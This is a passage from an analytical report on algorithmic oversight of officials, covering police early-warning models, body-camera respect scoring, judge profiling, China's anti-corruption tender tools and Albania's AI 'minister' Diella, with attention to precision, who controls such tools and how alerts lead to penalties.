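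| | Old thresholds | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, had an adverse event | 43 | 48 |
| Flagged, had none | 624 | 427 |
| Not flagged, had an adverse event | 40 | 35 |
| Precision | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| Recall | 52% | 58% |

The old system flagged 44% of the officers in the test, so a flag meant almost nothing. The new model falsely flagged about 200 fewer officers, but nine in ten of those it flagged still had no adverse event. It correctly flagged five more of the 83 officers who did have one, a difference that could be due to chance. Preliminary results in a later paper, Helsby, Carton and colleagues' *Early Intervention Systems* (2018), differed, with 75% more correct flags and 20% fewer false ones than the old system.

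Carton and colleagues also tried to predict which emergency calls would end badly, as about one in 10,000 did. The model's predictions depended almost entirely on features of the call itself, such as its type and the travel time, and without them the model did no better than chance. A department might therefore prevent some harm by changing which officer it sends. The researchers cite a Texas officer who drew a gun on children at a pool party after answering two suicide calls on the same shift.

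The Charlotte department began using the model in November 2017. According to its slides, *The Evolution of Early Intervention Systems (EIS)* (2024), the software ranks officers daily and a captain reviews the 5% with the highest scores. The captain either dismisses the risk or alerts the officer's direct supervisor, who recommends what to do. The officer's chain of command then has to approve the recommendation.

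All of these steps take place inside the department, which also supplied the labels. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that internal affairs rulings may not reflect how often officers are at fault. If a department rarely upholds complaints, a model trained on its rulings will rate few of its officers as risky.

### Counting complaints in Chicago

The labelling problem is acute in Chicago, where investigators upheld only 3.1% of complaints about on-duty conduct between 2010 and 2018. Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024), in *Predicting Police Misconduct*, used the city's police records to predict which officers would have such a complaint upheld in the next two years. The share of complaints upheld rose after 2016, which the researchers treat as an improvement in the data. A model trained on the earlier records still made useful predictions about the later period, so it had learned more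 than which complaints lenient investigators tended to uphold.

The 1% of officers with the highest scores were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to have an upheld complaint. But only 1.9% of all officers had one, so the rate in the top group was about 13%. The top 5%, roughly 600 officers, accounted for about 22% of the misconduct, so dismissing all of them would still have left more than three-quarters of it.

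Stoddard and colleagues found that measures of activity, such as arrests and guns recovered, explained less than half of the variation in predicted risk, and that most of the busy officers were not high-risk. These findings address a common objection to the models, which is that they penalize hard work because an officer who makes more arrests also attracts more complaints.

The researchers also found that a department can get much of the benefit without machine learning by ranking officers by how many complaints they received in the past two years. This works only if the count includes complaints that investigators did not uphold. The researchers' policy brief, *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems* (2024), reports that a model restricted to upheld complaints was not much better than random guessing.

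Using unproven complaints can be unfair to officers. Schofield (2024) notes in the *South Seattle Emerald* that someone with a grudge could file enough of them to get an officer flagged. This risk seems tolerable if a flag leads to a conversation with a supervisor, but much less so if it can keep the officer from being promoted. That is a good reason to keep the scores out of disciplinary decisions, but doing so also limits how much they can benefit the public.

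### What police departments did with the models

Chicago never fully used the system that the University of Chicago Crime Lab, where Stoddard and colleagues work, developed at no cost to the city. According to WTTW News' *Chicago Paid $2.7M for System Designed to Flag Officers With Multiple Complaints* (2026), officials could have launched it citywide in May 2021, but police leaders moved the staff assigned to run it to patrol duty. The city has since scrapped the system.

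Chicago has instead paid $2.7 million to Benchmark Analytics, a company led by a former mayor's chief of staff. The city told WTTW News that it had no records of a competitive process, or of a decision to do without one, which is a red flag in a public contract. O'Malley's *April Progress Report* (2026), a memo from the police department's chief of staff, says the department selected Benchmark in 2025, but the contract that WTTW News obtained dates from November 2024.

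The department plans to launch the new system by the end of June 2027. It expects to flag about 4% of its 12,312 employees each year, and expects them to account for about a quarter of all investigations. It says it will not use the system for discipline or promotion. A federal court order requires the city to have such a system, and an independent monitor must approve the policy for using it. This gives outsiders some control, which Charlotte's procedure does not.

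Benchmark's main early-warning product uses technology from the same University of Chicago programme that produced the Charlotte model. The civilian police monitor in Madison, Wisconsin, recommended it in *Early Intervention Recommendations* (2025), citing the company's own figures. In those figures, 85% of flagged officers were true positives, and the top-scoring 5% of officers included 20 to 40% of all true positives. Together, these imply that 11% to 21% of all officers had the outcome the company was predicting. The product must therefore predict something much more common than an upheld complaint in Chicago, and its 85% precision is not comparable with the 10% in Charlotte.

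The company also reports that citizen complaints fell 48% at ten agencies that adopted its product. Without figures for similar agencies that did not adopt it, nobody can say how much of the fall the software caused. The monitor's interim advice was to rank Madison's officers by their internal affairs cases over two years and help the top 5%, which would cost far less.

Better predictions help only if the department responds effectively. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System* (Katz, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) studied over 2,000 officers in Phoenix, where the department used thresholds to flag officers. None of the system's indicators had a predictive validity above 4%, and problem behaviour did not fall significantly after the system began. Stoddard and colleagues calculate that targeted training would save a city money, but they assume that it cuts misconduct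 by 20%, a figure based on a separate study of training. New York's police still used thresholds in late 2025 and also describe their programme as non-disciplinary, according to the NYPD's *Early Intervention Program Summary*.

### Measuring respect in body-camera footage

Complaints record only the encounters that somebody reported. Body cameras also record ordinary traffic stops, far more of them than supervisors could watch. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017), in *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, analysed 981 stops of black and white drivers in Oakland, California, from April 2014. The work had three stages:

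1. People read 414 things that officers had said and rated how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial each one was. At least ten people rated each remark, without knowing the driver's race.
2. The researchers used these ratings to fit a model that scores respect from features of the wording. Apologies, thanks and concern for the driver's safety raise the score, while informal titles such as "my man" lower it.
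3. They applied the model to all 36,738 usable remarks in the footage and compared the scores by the driver's race.

Officers spoke less respectfully to black drivers. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the officer's race, the outcome of the stop and whether there was a search. The seriousness of the offence did not explain it either. The difference was small for any single remark, with a standardised coefficient of 0.05, but it widened over the course of a stop.

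The model's errors were about the same size as the differences between one human rater and the others. It is accurate enough to compare thousands of remarks, but not to discipline an officer over one. The model also works from transcripts, so it misses a sneer or a friendly tone.

Many officers contributed to the gap, not just a few rude ones. Among the 90 officers who had stopped both black and white drivers, the differences formed a roughly normal distribution, without the extreme cases that account for much of the disparity in some studies of street searches. An early intervention system that singles out the top 5% of officers would therefore leave most of the problem untouched. Changing training for the whole department would fit the finding better.

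The City of Oakland said its police department had volunteered for the research. One of the researchers, Jennifer Eberhardt, was already helping with the department's reforms at the invitation of a federal judge and monitor. A department that expects to be embarrassed can decline to share its footage.

Oakland's raters largely agreed with one another, but *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026), from a newer project in Los Angeles, suggests that one standard of respect may not suit everyone. The researchers recruited raters with police experience, raters who had been arrested or imprisoned, and other residents. A rater's group significantly predicted the ratings, while age, gender and race did not. The researchers then trained a model to predict how a particular kind of rater would judge a stop, instead of averaging the ratings of all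 raters.

The evidence about former prisoners and arrestees is thin because only two raters came from that group, compared with five who had police experience and 20 other residents. Disagreement of this kind matters less for the Oakland result, because Voigt and colleagues applied the same scale to black and white drivers. It matters more if a department wants to set a minimum score, because someone then has to decide whose idea of respect to use. Rosenbaum (2025) proposes combining camera data with surveys of people who have dealt with the police, and making how officers treat people a central measure of police performance.

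### Timing and profiling judges

Software can measure how long judges delay cases without assessing who should win. In Brazil, the legal news site JOTA created Rui Barbot, a bot that follows Supreme Court cases and posts on Twitter when one has gone a long time without movement. It is named after Rui Barbosa, a jurist who wrote that delayed justice is injustice.

A case can stall even when the judge is not idle, since the court may be waiting for prosecutors or for a related ruling. But a justice can also delay a case deliberately, for example by asking for more time to study it after colleagues have begun to vote. In December 2022 the court limited such requests to 90 days. A bot that checks that deadline can apply a firm rule, but if a bot reports only how many days a case has been idle, readers have to guess why.

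Comparing how judges decide is more contentious. In 2016 the French lawyer Michaël Benesty published software-generated statistics showing large differences in how often particular judges rejected appeals against deportation orders. In March 2019 France made it a crime, under Article 33 of Law 2019-222, to reuse the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. Researchers can still compare whole courts.

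The Constitutional Council upheld the ban that month. It accepted that profiling could lead litigants to seek out favourable judges and put pressure on judges. The statistics can also mislead. A judge who handles the weakest appeals will look harsh, and French panels issue a single decision without revealing how each member voted, so a judge named on a decision may have voted against it.

Critics reply that judges exercise public power openly, and that people are entitled to know if the outcome of an appeal depends on which judge hears it. Experienced lawyers already know which judges are strict, so the ban mainly keeps that knowledge from people who cannot afford such lawyers. The ban also blocks research into bias.

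The statistical objections are serious, but they are a stronger argument for better methods than for prison sentences. If a court assigns similar cases to judges at random, differences between the cases are unlikely to explain large differences between the judges' decisions. Random assignment also helped economists detect favouritism among customs inspectors in Madagascar. A narrower law could have allowed such research and still punished people who use profiles to intimidate judges.

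### Watching legislators in the chamber

In July 2021 the Belgian artist Dries Depoorter launched *The Flemish Scrollers*, which used software to monitor the live video of the Flemish parliament for politicians holding phones. The software identified them by face recognition and posted clips on social media, tagging them with a request to stay focused. Two years earlier, the head of the Flemish government had drawn criticism for playing a game on his phone during a debate.

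The software could detect a phone but not whether the politician was using it to read an amendment or play a game. The project worked as satire, but counting its clips would be a poor way to measure diligence, partly because members could lower their counts by staying away from the chamber.

Votes and speeches are more informative. The California news organisation CalMatters runs Digital Democracy, a database of legislators' votes, remarks in hearings and donations. Software searches it for unusual patterns and drafts tip sheets for reporters. In 2024 CalMatters used the database to show that Democratic legislators voted "no" less than 1% of the time. They often let a bill die by not voting, which has the same effect as a "no" but gives opponents less to cite against them.

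Such a tool can show that a legislator received money from an industry and then did not vote on a bill the industry opposed, but it cannot show that the money was the reason, because donors also give to politicians who already agree with them. A reporter can ask the legislator for an explanation before publishing. Neither Depoorter's posts nor Rosie's automated tweets about expenses included this step.

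### Identifying officers by their faces

All of these tools start with an official's name, so the hardest case is an officer who hides it. During the immigration raids of 2025 and 2026, many US federal agents wore masks and showed no name or badge number. In August 2025 an activist based in the Netherlands told *Politico* that volunteers had used AI to help identify at least 20 masked agents.

The argument for using face recognition to identify police officers is that it helps hold them accountable. People who want to complain about an officer or sue one usually need to know the officer's identity, which is difficult to find out if the agency permits masks. Police also use face recognition on the public, so a ban that applied only to citizens would let only the state use it.

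The Department of Homeland Security says that agents wear masks to protect themselves and their families from threats. Publishing an officer's name exposes that officer to anyone with a grievance, including people who would not file a formal complaint. It also exposes officers who have done nothing wrong, since a face search identifies whoever was in the picture.

Misidentification is a separate danger, and it grows with the number of faces searched. If software compares a photograph with 10 million others and wrongly matches one pair in a million, it will return about ten wrong people, and it can return the right one only if that person is in the collection. Masks increase the danger, because software that fills in the hidden part of a face produces only a guess.

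After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people online shared AI-generated pictures of the masked agent's supposed face, along with a wrong name. Strangers then accused men with that name, including the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, who had no connection to the shooting. Journalists identified the agent from court records, which they could check before publishing.

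Legislators have proposed opposite remedies. In June 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill that would make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to publish a federal officer's name with the intent to obstruct a criminal investigation or an immigration operation. The intent requirement would protect some journalism, but a reporter might still have to argue about motives in court. In July 2025 Senators Alex Padilla and Cory Booker introduced the VISIBLE Act, which would require immigration officers to display identification and would ban most masks.

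A legible badge number would remove much of the reason to use face recognition to identify officers. It lets an investigator or a court find the officer without giving strangers a name and home address, and people are less likely to misread a number than software is to mismatch a masked face. But it helps only if the agency holding the list of numbers responds to requests. States also have limited power to impose identification rules on federal agents. California banned most masks for officers in September 2025, but in February 2026 a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing the ban against federal agents because it did not apply equally to the state's own police.

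## Who controls the tool: China's party discipline systems and Albania's Diella

Even an accurate monitoring tool is of little use if the wrong people control it. Control consists of four powers, and anyone who holds one of them can use it to protect an official.

| Power | How it can protect an official | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the targets | Leave out the official's office | Ukrainian ministers whose declarations passed the automated check lost priority for full verification |
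| Supplying the data | Withhold or alter records | IT staff at Madagascar's main port kept 7.2% of declarations from the outside company |
| Receiving the alerts | Ignore them, or warn the official | A captain in Charlotte can dismiss the risk |
| Switching it off | End the programme or take away its staff | Chicago's police leaders moved the system's staff to patrol duty |

Outsiders often cannot tell how the people who hold these powers use them. The rules behind Ukraine's risk rating, for example, are secret. China and Albania are useful cases because the press has reported who holds the powers there. In China, the ruling party uses software to catch lower-ranking officials. In Albania, the prime minister appointed an AI "minister" to clean up public contracts, and prosecutors then accused the heads of the agency that built it of rigging contracts.

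### Zero Trust

The best-known Chinese system is "Zero Trust". Almost everything outsiders know about it comes from one February 2019 article in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, Chen's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. The article reported that the system had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012, although it ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area.

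The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed Zero Trust with the Communist Party's internal control bodies. According to a summary of the article on Dailymotion, a video site, the software could cross-reference more than 150 protected central and local government databases. It looked for suspicious property transfers, land purchases, construction projects and house demolitions, and for unusual increases in bank savings. If the result exceeded a set level, the software alerted the authorities. For example, an official might approve compensation for demolished houses and receive a large bank deposit a month later, which would raise questions only when the two records were compared.

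Zero Trust had the kind of data that Ukraine's agency lacks, but the officials it might embarrass had a lot of influence over it. The choice of the 30 places depended partly on which officials were strong enough to object. The places were mostly poor and far from the centres of power, and a researcher on the project told the newspaper that the aim was to "avoid triggering large-scale resistance among bureaucrats", especially the most powerful ones.

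The alerts also stayed within the hierarchy. Another researcher said that a superior could contact the official and perhaps prevent bigger mistakes. This might help a junior official who has accepted one expensive gift. But if the superior is taking a share of the bribes, both of them learn from the alert that they need to hide the evidence.

Some local governments apparently held the fourth power too. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2019), relaying the newspaper's account, names Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, as places that were shutting down the system. In the retelling in Harin's *Chinese Officials Are Shutting Down AI For Corrupt Detection* (2019), a researcher said this was because officials were not comfortable with the new technology.

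This story is plausible, but one newspaper article is weak evidence for it, and the article's headline phrases the claim that Zero Trust was "too efficient" as a question. The websites that repeated the story added no reporting, so they do not confirm it. People who had worked on the system gave the explanation for the shutdown, and they had a reason to blame the officials rather than the software. A county might also abandon a system because it costs too much or raises too many false alarms. The article gives the number of officials caught but not the number flagged, so readers cannot calculate the system's precision.

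The figure of 8,721 is also surprisingly high. The party disciplined about 2.3 million people from 2013 to 2018, according to its own totals, cited in *From Purge to Control* (Pei, 2025). If the 30 places had 1% of those cases, or about 23,000, Zero Trust would have contributed to more than a third of them. That is possible but would be remarkable for an experiment. The 8,721 may include cases in which the software played a small part, or which inspectors would have found anyway.

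The article also said that most of those caught kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Such leniency was normal. According to Pei's figures, 77 to 79% of the people the party disciplined each year between 2017 and 2023 received light penalties. The leniency is therefore weak evidence that local officials were protecting one another.

The article is reasonable evidence that the system existed and that people who worked on it expected officials to resist, but weak evidence that the system worked well or that some places turned it off because of its success.

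### Odd scores among 26 bidders

China's recent use of AI on public tenders is better documented, partly because the party wants people to know about it. The party's favourite example comes from Jiangshan, a small city in Zhejiang province, where 26 companies bid to install urban lighting. In an article for the business news outlet Yicai, *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹，核查定案还需人类顺藤摸瓜*, 吕 (2026) describes how the city's discipline commission, the local branch of the party's anti-corruption body, reanalysed the tender years later. The winner's qualifications and technical strengths were unremarkable, but its marks for them were far above average. The software issued warnings about unfair experts and collusion among bidders.

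The winner of a fair tender should also score well, so a high mark is suspicious only when it is higher than the firm's record justifies. Suppose experts give technical marks out of 40, and most of the 26 firms get between 26 and 32. A firm with the best equipment and the most experience might deserve 38, but a firm with average equipment and experience probably doesn't.

Some Chinese tools instead compare the experts' marks and flag any expert who scores a firm much higher than the others do. This works if the firm has bribed one expert out of five, but if it has bribed all five, their marks will agree, and only comparing those marks with the firm's qualifications will reveal the problem.

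Investigators followed the Jiangshan alert to Feng Jiang, who had headed the financing and construction section of the city's centre for managing state assets. The owner of the winning firm had used Feng as a go-between and paid 500,000 yuan. The owner wanted to influence the person in charge of the tender, according to Yicai, or members of the committees that reviewed bids, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The discipline commission detained Feng in January 2025, and a court imposed a two-and-a-half-year prison sentence that November.

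After the first discovery, investigators used the system to recheck other projects involving Feng and the other suspects. iFeng's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026) reports that they found a 2020 purchase for which Feng had written the specifications around one company's products and received over 200,000 yuan. Focusing on a proven bribe-taker's past projects is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, because wrongdoing is much more common in those projects than in others.

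A simpler check, a "project-splitting" model, flagged two contracts in Wugang, a city in Hunan. A state-owned company had divided work on the two side lanes of one main road into separate contracts worth about 3.25 million and 2.77 million yuan. Each was below the 4 million at which building contracts require an open tender, but together they came to over 6 million. Staff confirmed that both had the same owner, location, type of work and source of funds. The discipline authorities have opened investigations into three people, including the company's chairman and general manager. Whether the three did anything corrupt is not yet known, since a manager can split a contract to save time as well as to favour a friend.

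The party's central discipline commission chose to publicise the Jiangshan case, and state television featured it in a documentary series in January 2026. The case shows that an odd score can lead investigators to a bribe, but not how many odd scores led them to honest experts with unusual preferences.

### National guidelines and local totals

China has since made such tools national policy. At its January 2026 meeting, the central discipline commission called for a digital system of inspection and supervision (China Daily, 2026). In February the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and seven other agencies issued guidelines on AI in public tendering. The agencies want software to flag irregularities in tender documents and bids, supervise the decisions of review committees, and pass clues about bid rigging to disciplinary and law enforcement authorities.

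Wang Conghu, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who has studied public purchasing for over 20 years, told iFeng that the tools have three main uses:

- **Before the tender**, they look for conditions that only one company can meet. In Hunan, a buyer enters the length and size of a planned road, and the system works out what qualifications the rules allow the buyer to demand.
- **During the evaluation**, they help experts to mark bids and flag unusual marks. Guizhou province has broken the objective part of the evaluation into 44 checks and the subjective part into 256 points, which software examines before the experts review them.
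- **Across many tenders**, they link records from different departments. If the same six firms keep bidding together and the same one always wins, the software can check whether they share owners, staff or the computer on which someone prepared their bids.

Only the first of the three uses can prevent an abuse rather than just detect it. It also leaves officials less discretion, which probably stops tailored specifications more reliably than looking for them afterwards.

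The published totals are large. By June 2026, a model in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, had screened more than 200,000 bid documents and helped police solve 324 cases of bid rigging. In September, Anhui ordered a joint human and AI review of every construction project since 2021. A platform in Shanghai began trial operation on 28 May and had re-examined 12,000 past projects by late November. Sichuan and Jiangxi provinces are also rechecking old projects.

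The tools are hard to judge from these totals. The Hefei figure leaves out the number of alerts, and one case may involve dozens of bids, so dividing 324 by 200,000 would be meaningless. It is also unknown how many of those cases involved an official, and therefore how much of Hefei's work is upward oversight. Shanghai's figure measures only how much the software has processed, not what it found.

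Wang warns that the data may be incomplete and that generative AI can invent things. Wang has also noticed that some buyers now hesitate to have even normal meetings with companies. This caution may prevent some bribes, but a buyer who never talks to suppliers will find it harder to write a good specification.

### Does a leadership that watches its subordinates practise upward oversight?

Xiong, who supports the Chinese approach, argues in *The Sword That Cuts Inward* that Zhejiang's system monitors people who hold public power, not ordinary citizens, and issues warnings only when officials' use of their authority departs from established norms. In Xiong's view, Western critics assume that all Chinese surveillance is aimed at the public and overlook a system built to constrain the state.

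Xiong has a point about Feng Jiang, who had power over public contracts and sold it, which harmed the residents of Jiangshan. They benefit from Feng's removal whatever the party's motives were.

The party also punishes some high-ranking officials. It disciplined or investigated 49 officials at the level of minister or provincial leader in 2023, and 73 in the first nine months of 2024. But these figures cover the whole discipline system, and most of the publicised cases that began with software involve much lower-ranking people. The most senior official iFeng lists among those caught with the help of AI, big data or blockchain is a former department head at the securities regulator, accused of accepting 2,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether.

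The people at the top hold all four powers, or can take them. The party's leaders decide which offices to monitor, state bodies supply the data, and the discipline authorities receive the alerts. In the 2019 account of Zero Trust, counties could still switch the system off. A county that did so now would be defying a policy of eight central agencies, so local officials will find it harder to escape monitoring. The policy also gives the centre more power over them, and nobody outside can check how the centre uses it.

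The rules that the discipline authorities enforce go well beyond corruption. Pei compared the party's 2003 discipline code with the 2023 version:

| Part of the code | Articles in 2003 | Articles in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Political discipline | 15 | 28 |
| Organisational discipline | 12 | 17 |
| Integrity and other violations | 103 | 61 |

The newer rules punish members for "recklessly criticizing the party's major policies", for reading banned publications in private, and for changing the itinerary of a private trip abroad without approval. In Pei's sample of disciplined senior and mid-level officials from 2023 and 2024, the party accused about 10 to 25% of breaking rules added since 2015. Pei concludes that the campaign has shifted from purging rivals to controlling officials in general.

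The bidding tools check marks, prices and company records, and there is no sign that they search for disloyalty. But a system like Zero Trust, which covered officials' personal lives as well as their work, could easily do so. A database of travel records can reveal a trip paid for by a bribe or an unauthorised stop on an innocent trip. Even if the software looked only for corruption, outsiders would struggle to notice if the leadership pursued critics and spared allies, because the critics might well be guilty and each case would look fair.

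Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, makes a similar argument. Kam credits AI with speeding up investigations. In one case, the language model DeepSeek took 72 hours to identify a bribery network that used 20 shell companies, work that would have taken people three months. But Kam warns that tying AI to the party's political norms could centralise power. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes in detail how the same state also uses AI on the public. The party therefore both constrains power and controls citizens, so Xiong draws too sharp a contrast between the two.

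China's upward oversight therefore covers section heads, company chairmen and, when the leadership chooses, ministers. None of the systems described here monitors the leadership or sends alerts to anyone outside the party's control. Pei notes that other countries have contained corruption more effectively with a free press, civil society and independent courts. Those institutions could also question who gets flagged and who does not.

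### What Albania promised

Albania's government promised much more than China's, although it had much less software. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella would become the minister for public procurement. Diella had started in January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's note, describes the new job as overseeing tenders and assessing each bid independently. According to AP, Rama said that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption".

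The appointment was legally symbolic, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

The announcement combined two jobs, checking how officials evaluate bids and evaluating the bids directly. The first is a form of upward oversight. The second replaces the officials, so somebody then has to check the tool. Software can't be bribed, but people write its instructions, choose its data and can overrule it, so a person who wanted to steer a contract would bribe or threaten one of them instead.

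### What Diella has done so far

There is no public evidence that Diella has decided a tender or caught a corrupt official. The German broadcaster DW found the avatar still greeting visitors to e-Albania and giving simple answers. IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that it was not known whether Diella had been trained as an independent system. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* noted that the government had not published details of how the software would work. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable but has not said who will audit them.

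Official statements suggest that most of the work remains to be done. In September 2026, a year after the appointment, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the aim was to bring AI into public procurement by autumn of the following year, according to a government press release (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*). In an October headline, Abc News reported that she had promised it "within autumn", which may be shorthand for the same target.

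On 17 November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). Diella "is being prepared" to help with every stage, from technical specifications to bid evaluation. It will also draw on more than 40 public registers to fill in a virtual file for each company, so bidders will no longer have to collect documents. The government now says people will make the decisions. That is a sensible retreat from the original promise, but it makes Diella sound more like an assistant to public buyers than a check on them. Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni.

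Rama defended Albania's record by citing two common red flags. Procedures without competition fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and 23% of contracts in 2025 had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU. The figures are encouraging, but the accusations against the agency behind Diella show that they are weak evidence against wrongdoing.

### The investigation at AKSHI

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella with help from Microsoft. The agency is under the prime minister's authority and also runs e-Albania and other important government systems. In December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, took action against eight people in a case about AKSHI's tenders. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports the house arrest of Mirlinda Karçanaj, who headed the agency,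 and of her deputy, Hava Delibashi.

Prosecutors allege that two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri (some outlets write Beqiraj), led a criminal group that decided in advance who would win, with the help of senior officials. The case began with 12 tenders and grew to 19, with a combined ceiling of about 5.9 billion lek, or €59 million. Diella's own development is not among them, as IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) makes clear. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. But if they are, ordinary red flags would have missed much of the scheme:

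| Allegation | What the tender records would contain | Would a common red flag catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms took part only for show | Several bids | No, a count of bidders would look healthy |
| Threats made rivals drop their appeals | A withdrawn complaint | Probably not, unless the tool tracked withdrawals |
| Officials inflated the value of tenders | A high price | Perhaps, if similar contracts existed for comparison |
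| Officials took cash hidden in wine boxes | Nothing | No |

The agency also ran some of its tenders as state secrets. A tool that reads published records would have no data on those tenders, and AKSHI's managers would have had a say in whether a government tool had access to them. Prosecutors can use evidence that no procurement database contains, such as a businessman's testimony that someone held and threatened him to make him drop a complaint.

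French authorities arrested Beqiri on 24 July 2026, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant. Albanian police caught Agasi in the port city of Durrës on 26 August, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeal court overturned part of the seizure. Karçanaj, Beqiri and others have asked the High Court to release the assets that are still seized.

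By mid-August prosecutors had formally accused several people but indicted nobody. The High Court later replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a travel ban and twice-monthly reporting to the police. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* shows that she was still under investigation on 3 November. In the same inquiry, a court placed Vlora Hyseni, a former head of the state intelligence service, under house arrest because of alleged links to Agasi. In November prosecutors were considering organised crime charges against Hyseni, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's Former Spy Chief Faces New Corruption and Money Laundering Investigation* (2026).

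### Who would control Diella?

The arrests led people to ask whether the builders of an AI minister could program it to ignore some evidence of corruption or feed it inaccurate data. In a *New York Times* article, republished by Alfapress as *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a scholar named Hoxhaj answered that "only time will tell". Hoxhaj added that the government had not interfered in the investigation, and saw the agency's exposure as a hopeful sign.

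There is no evidence that anybody has tampered with Diella, but under the arrangement announced in 2025, tampering would have been easy to hide. The agency that built the tool also manages the state's data systems and buys a lot of technology, so it would have supplied data for checks on its own contracts. The agency answers to the prime minister, who could have limited the tool's targets or switched it off. No one has announced that alerts would go to the prosecutors, the audit office or the opposition.

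Albania could address this by dividing AKSHI's powers. Replacing its managers would not solve the problem, because their successors would hold the same powers. The state audit office could choose which tenders to check, including secret ones, and the software could send each alert to SPAK and the buyer at the same time, so that neither could suppress it without the other knowing. Parliament could require a public vote before anyone switched the tool off. The data would remain the weak point, since a ministry could still enter false records, but auditors could compare a random sample with the paper files.

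Albania already has a body, SPAK, that can act on such alerts against the government's wishes. It has pursued the head of an agency that answers to the prime minister, and on the day of the AKSHI arrests it asked parliament to lift the deputy prime minister's immunity. The courts have overruled SPAK on some seizures and on Karçanaj's house arrest. In Jiangshan, by contrast, the discipline commission ran the software, received the alert and detained the suspect. The commission answers to the party that appoints the officials it investigates.

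## What happens after an alert

An alert usually passes through several offices before an official faces any consequence. Someone has to open it, confirm the problem, refer the case, prove who was responsible and impose a penalty. Each office drops some cases, even when its staff are honest, because they run out of time or evidence.

The earlier example had 200 irregular contracts among 10,000, and the tool flagged 160 of them. Suppose that the later steps also go fairly well:

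| Step | Share that gets through | Irregular contracts left |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags the contract | 80% | 160 |
| Staff open the alert | 75% | 120 |
| The reviewer recognises the problem | 80% | 96 |
| The office refers the case to investigators | 75% | 72 |
| Investigators identify who was responsible | 75% | 54 |
| A prosecutor or disciplinary board brings charges | 67% | 36 |
| The case ends in a finding of guilt | 75% | 27 |
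| The penalty survives an appeal | 67% | 18 |

At most about a third of the cases drop out at any step, but only 18 of the 200 irregular contracts (9%) lead to a lasting penalty. An official who made 10,000 euros from each irregular contract would still profit on average unless the penalty exceeded about 111,000 euros.

A tool that flagged every irregular contract would raise the number of lasting penalties only from 18 to about 22. If prosecutors brought charges every time investigators identified someone, the number would rise to 27.

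In practice, the share of cases that drop out can be much larger. Brazil's lower house answered only 62 of 587 requests about expense claims, and in Ukraine only 7% of the false-declaration cases opened in 2025 reached court that year. Brazil's federal comptroller, the CGU, carried out 955 preliminary reviews of possible misconduct in 2025 and opened 41 disciplinary proceedings, according to its annual report, *Relatório de Gestão* (2026). It also decided 39 cases, which led to 15 dismissals and four suspensions. Some of those cases began in earlier years, so the figures do not follow one group of officials from start to finish.

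Dropping a case can be the right decision, because many suspicions are wrong. The CGU completed 20 formal inquiries into officials' wealth in 2025, and only three led to disciplinary proceedings. It now screens such cases before opening an inquiry, partly because some officials had become rich lawfully. Of the 63 cases it screened in 2025, it closed 26, sent 17 to the officials' own agencies and opened inquiries into 20.

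Correcting a purchase before the buyer signs a contract takes fewer steps than punishing someone afterwards, partly because nobody has to prove intent. In the example, reviewers recognise a problem in 96 contracts. If buyers fix three-quarters of those, they correct 72 contracts, four times the number that end in a penalty. But an official who tried to rig the purchase loses only that opportunity and can try again on the next purchase.

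### Matching alerts to the staff available

Staff can act only on the alerts they have time to examine, so a tool's overall precision and recall can be misleading. Suppose an audit office can check 100 contracts a year and has to choose between two tools:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 650 | 150 |
| Irregular contracts among the alerts | 160 | 75 |
| Precision | 25% | 50% |
| Recall | 80% | 38% |
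| Irregular contracts among the 100 highest scores | 30 | 60 |

Tool A flags more than twice as many irregular contracts, but the office would find twice as many with tool B. The figure that matters to this office is called precision at *k*, where *k* is the number of cases staff can examine:

precision at *k* = irregular contracts among the *k* highest scores / *k*

Here *k* is 100, so the precision is 30% for tool A and 60% for tool B. An office that could check 650 contracts might reasonably prefer tool A.

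Precision at *k* counts every irregular contract equally. An office that cares mainly about money could instead add up the likely losses in the cases it has time to check. By that measure, an alert about a motorway contract may deserve more of an auditor's time than one about printer paper, even if the motorway alert turns out to be false and the other correct.

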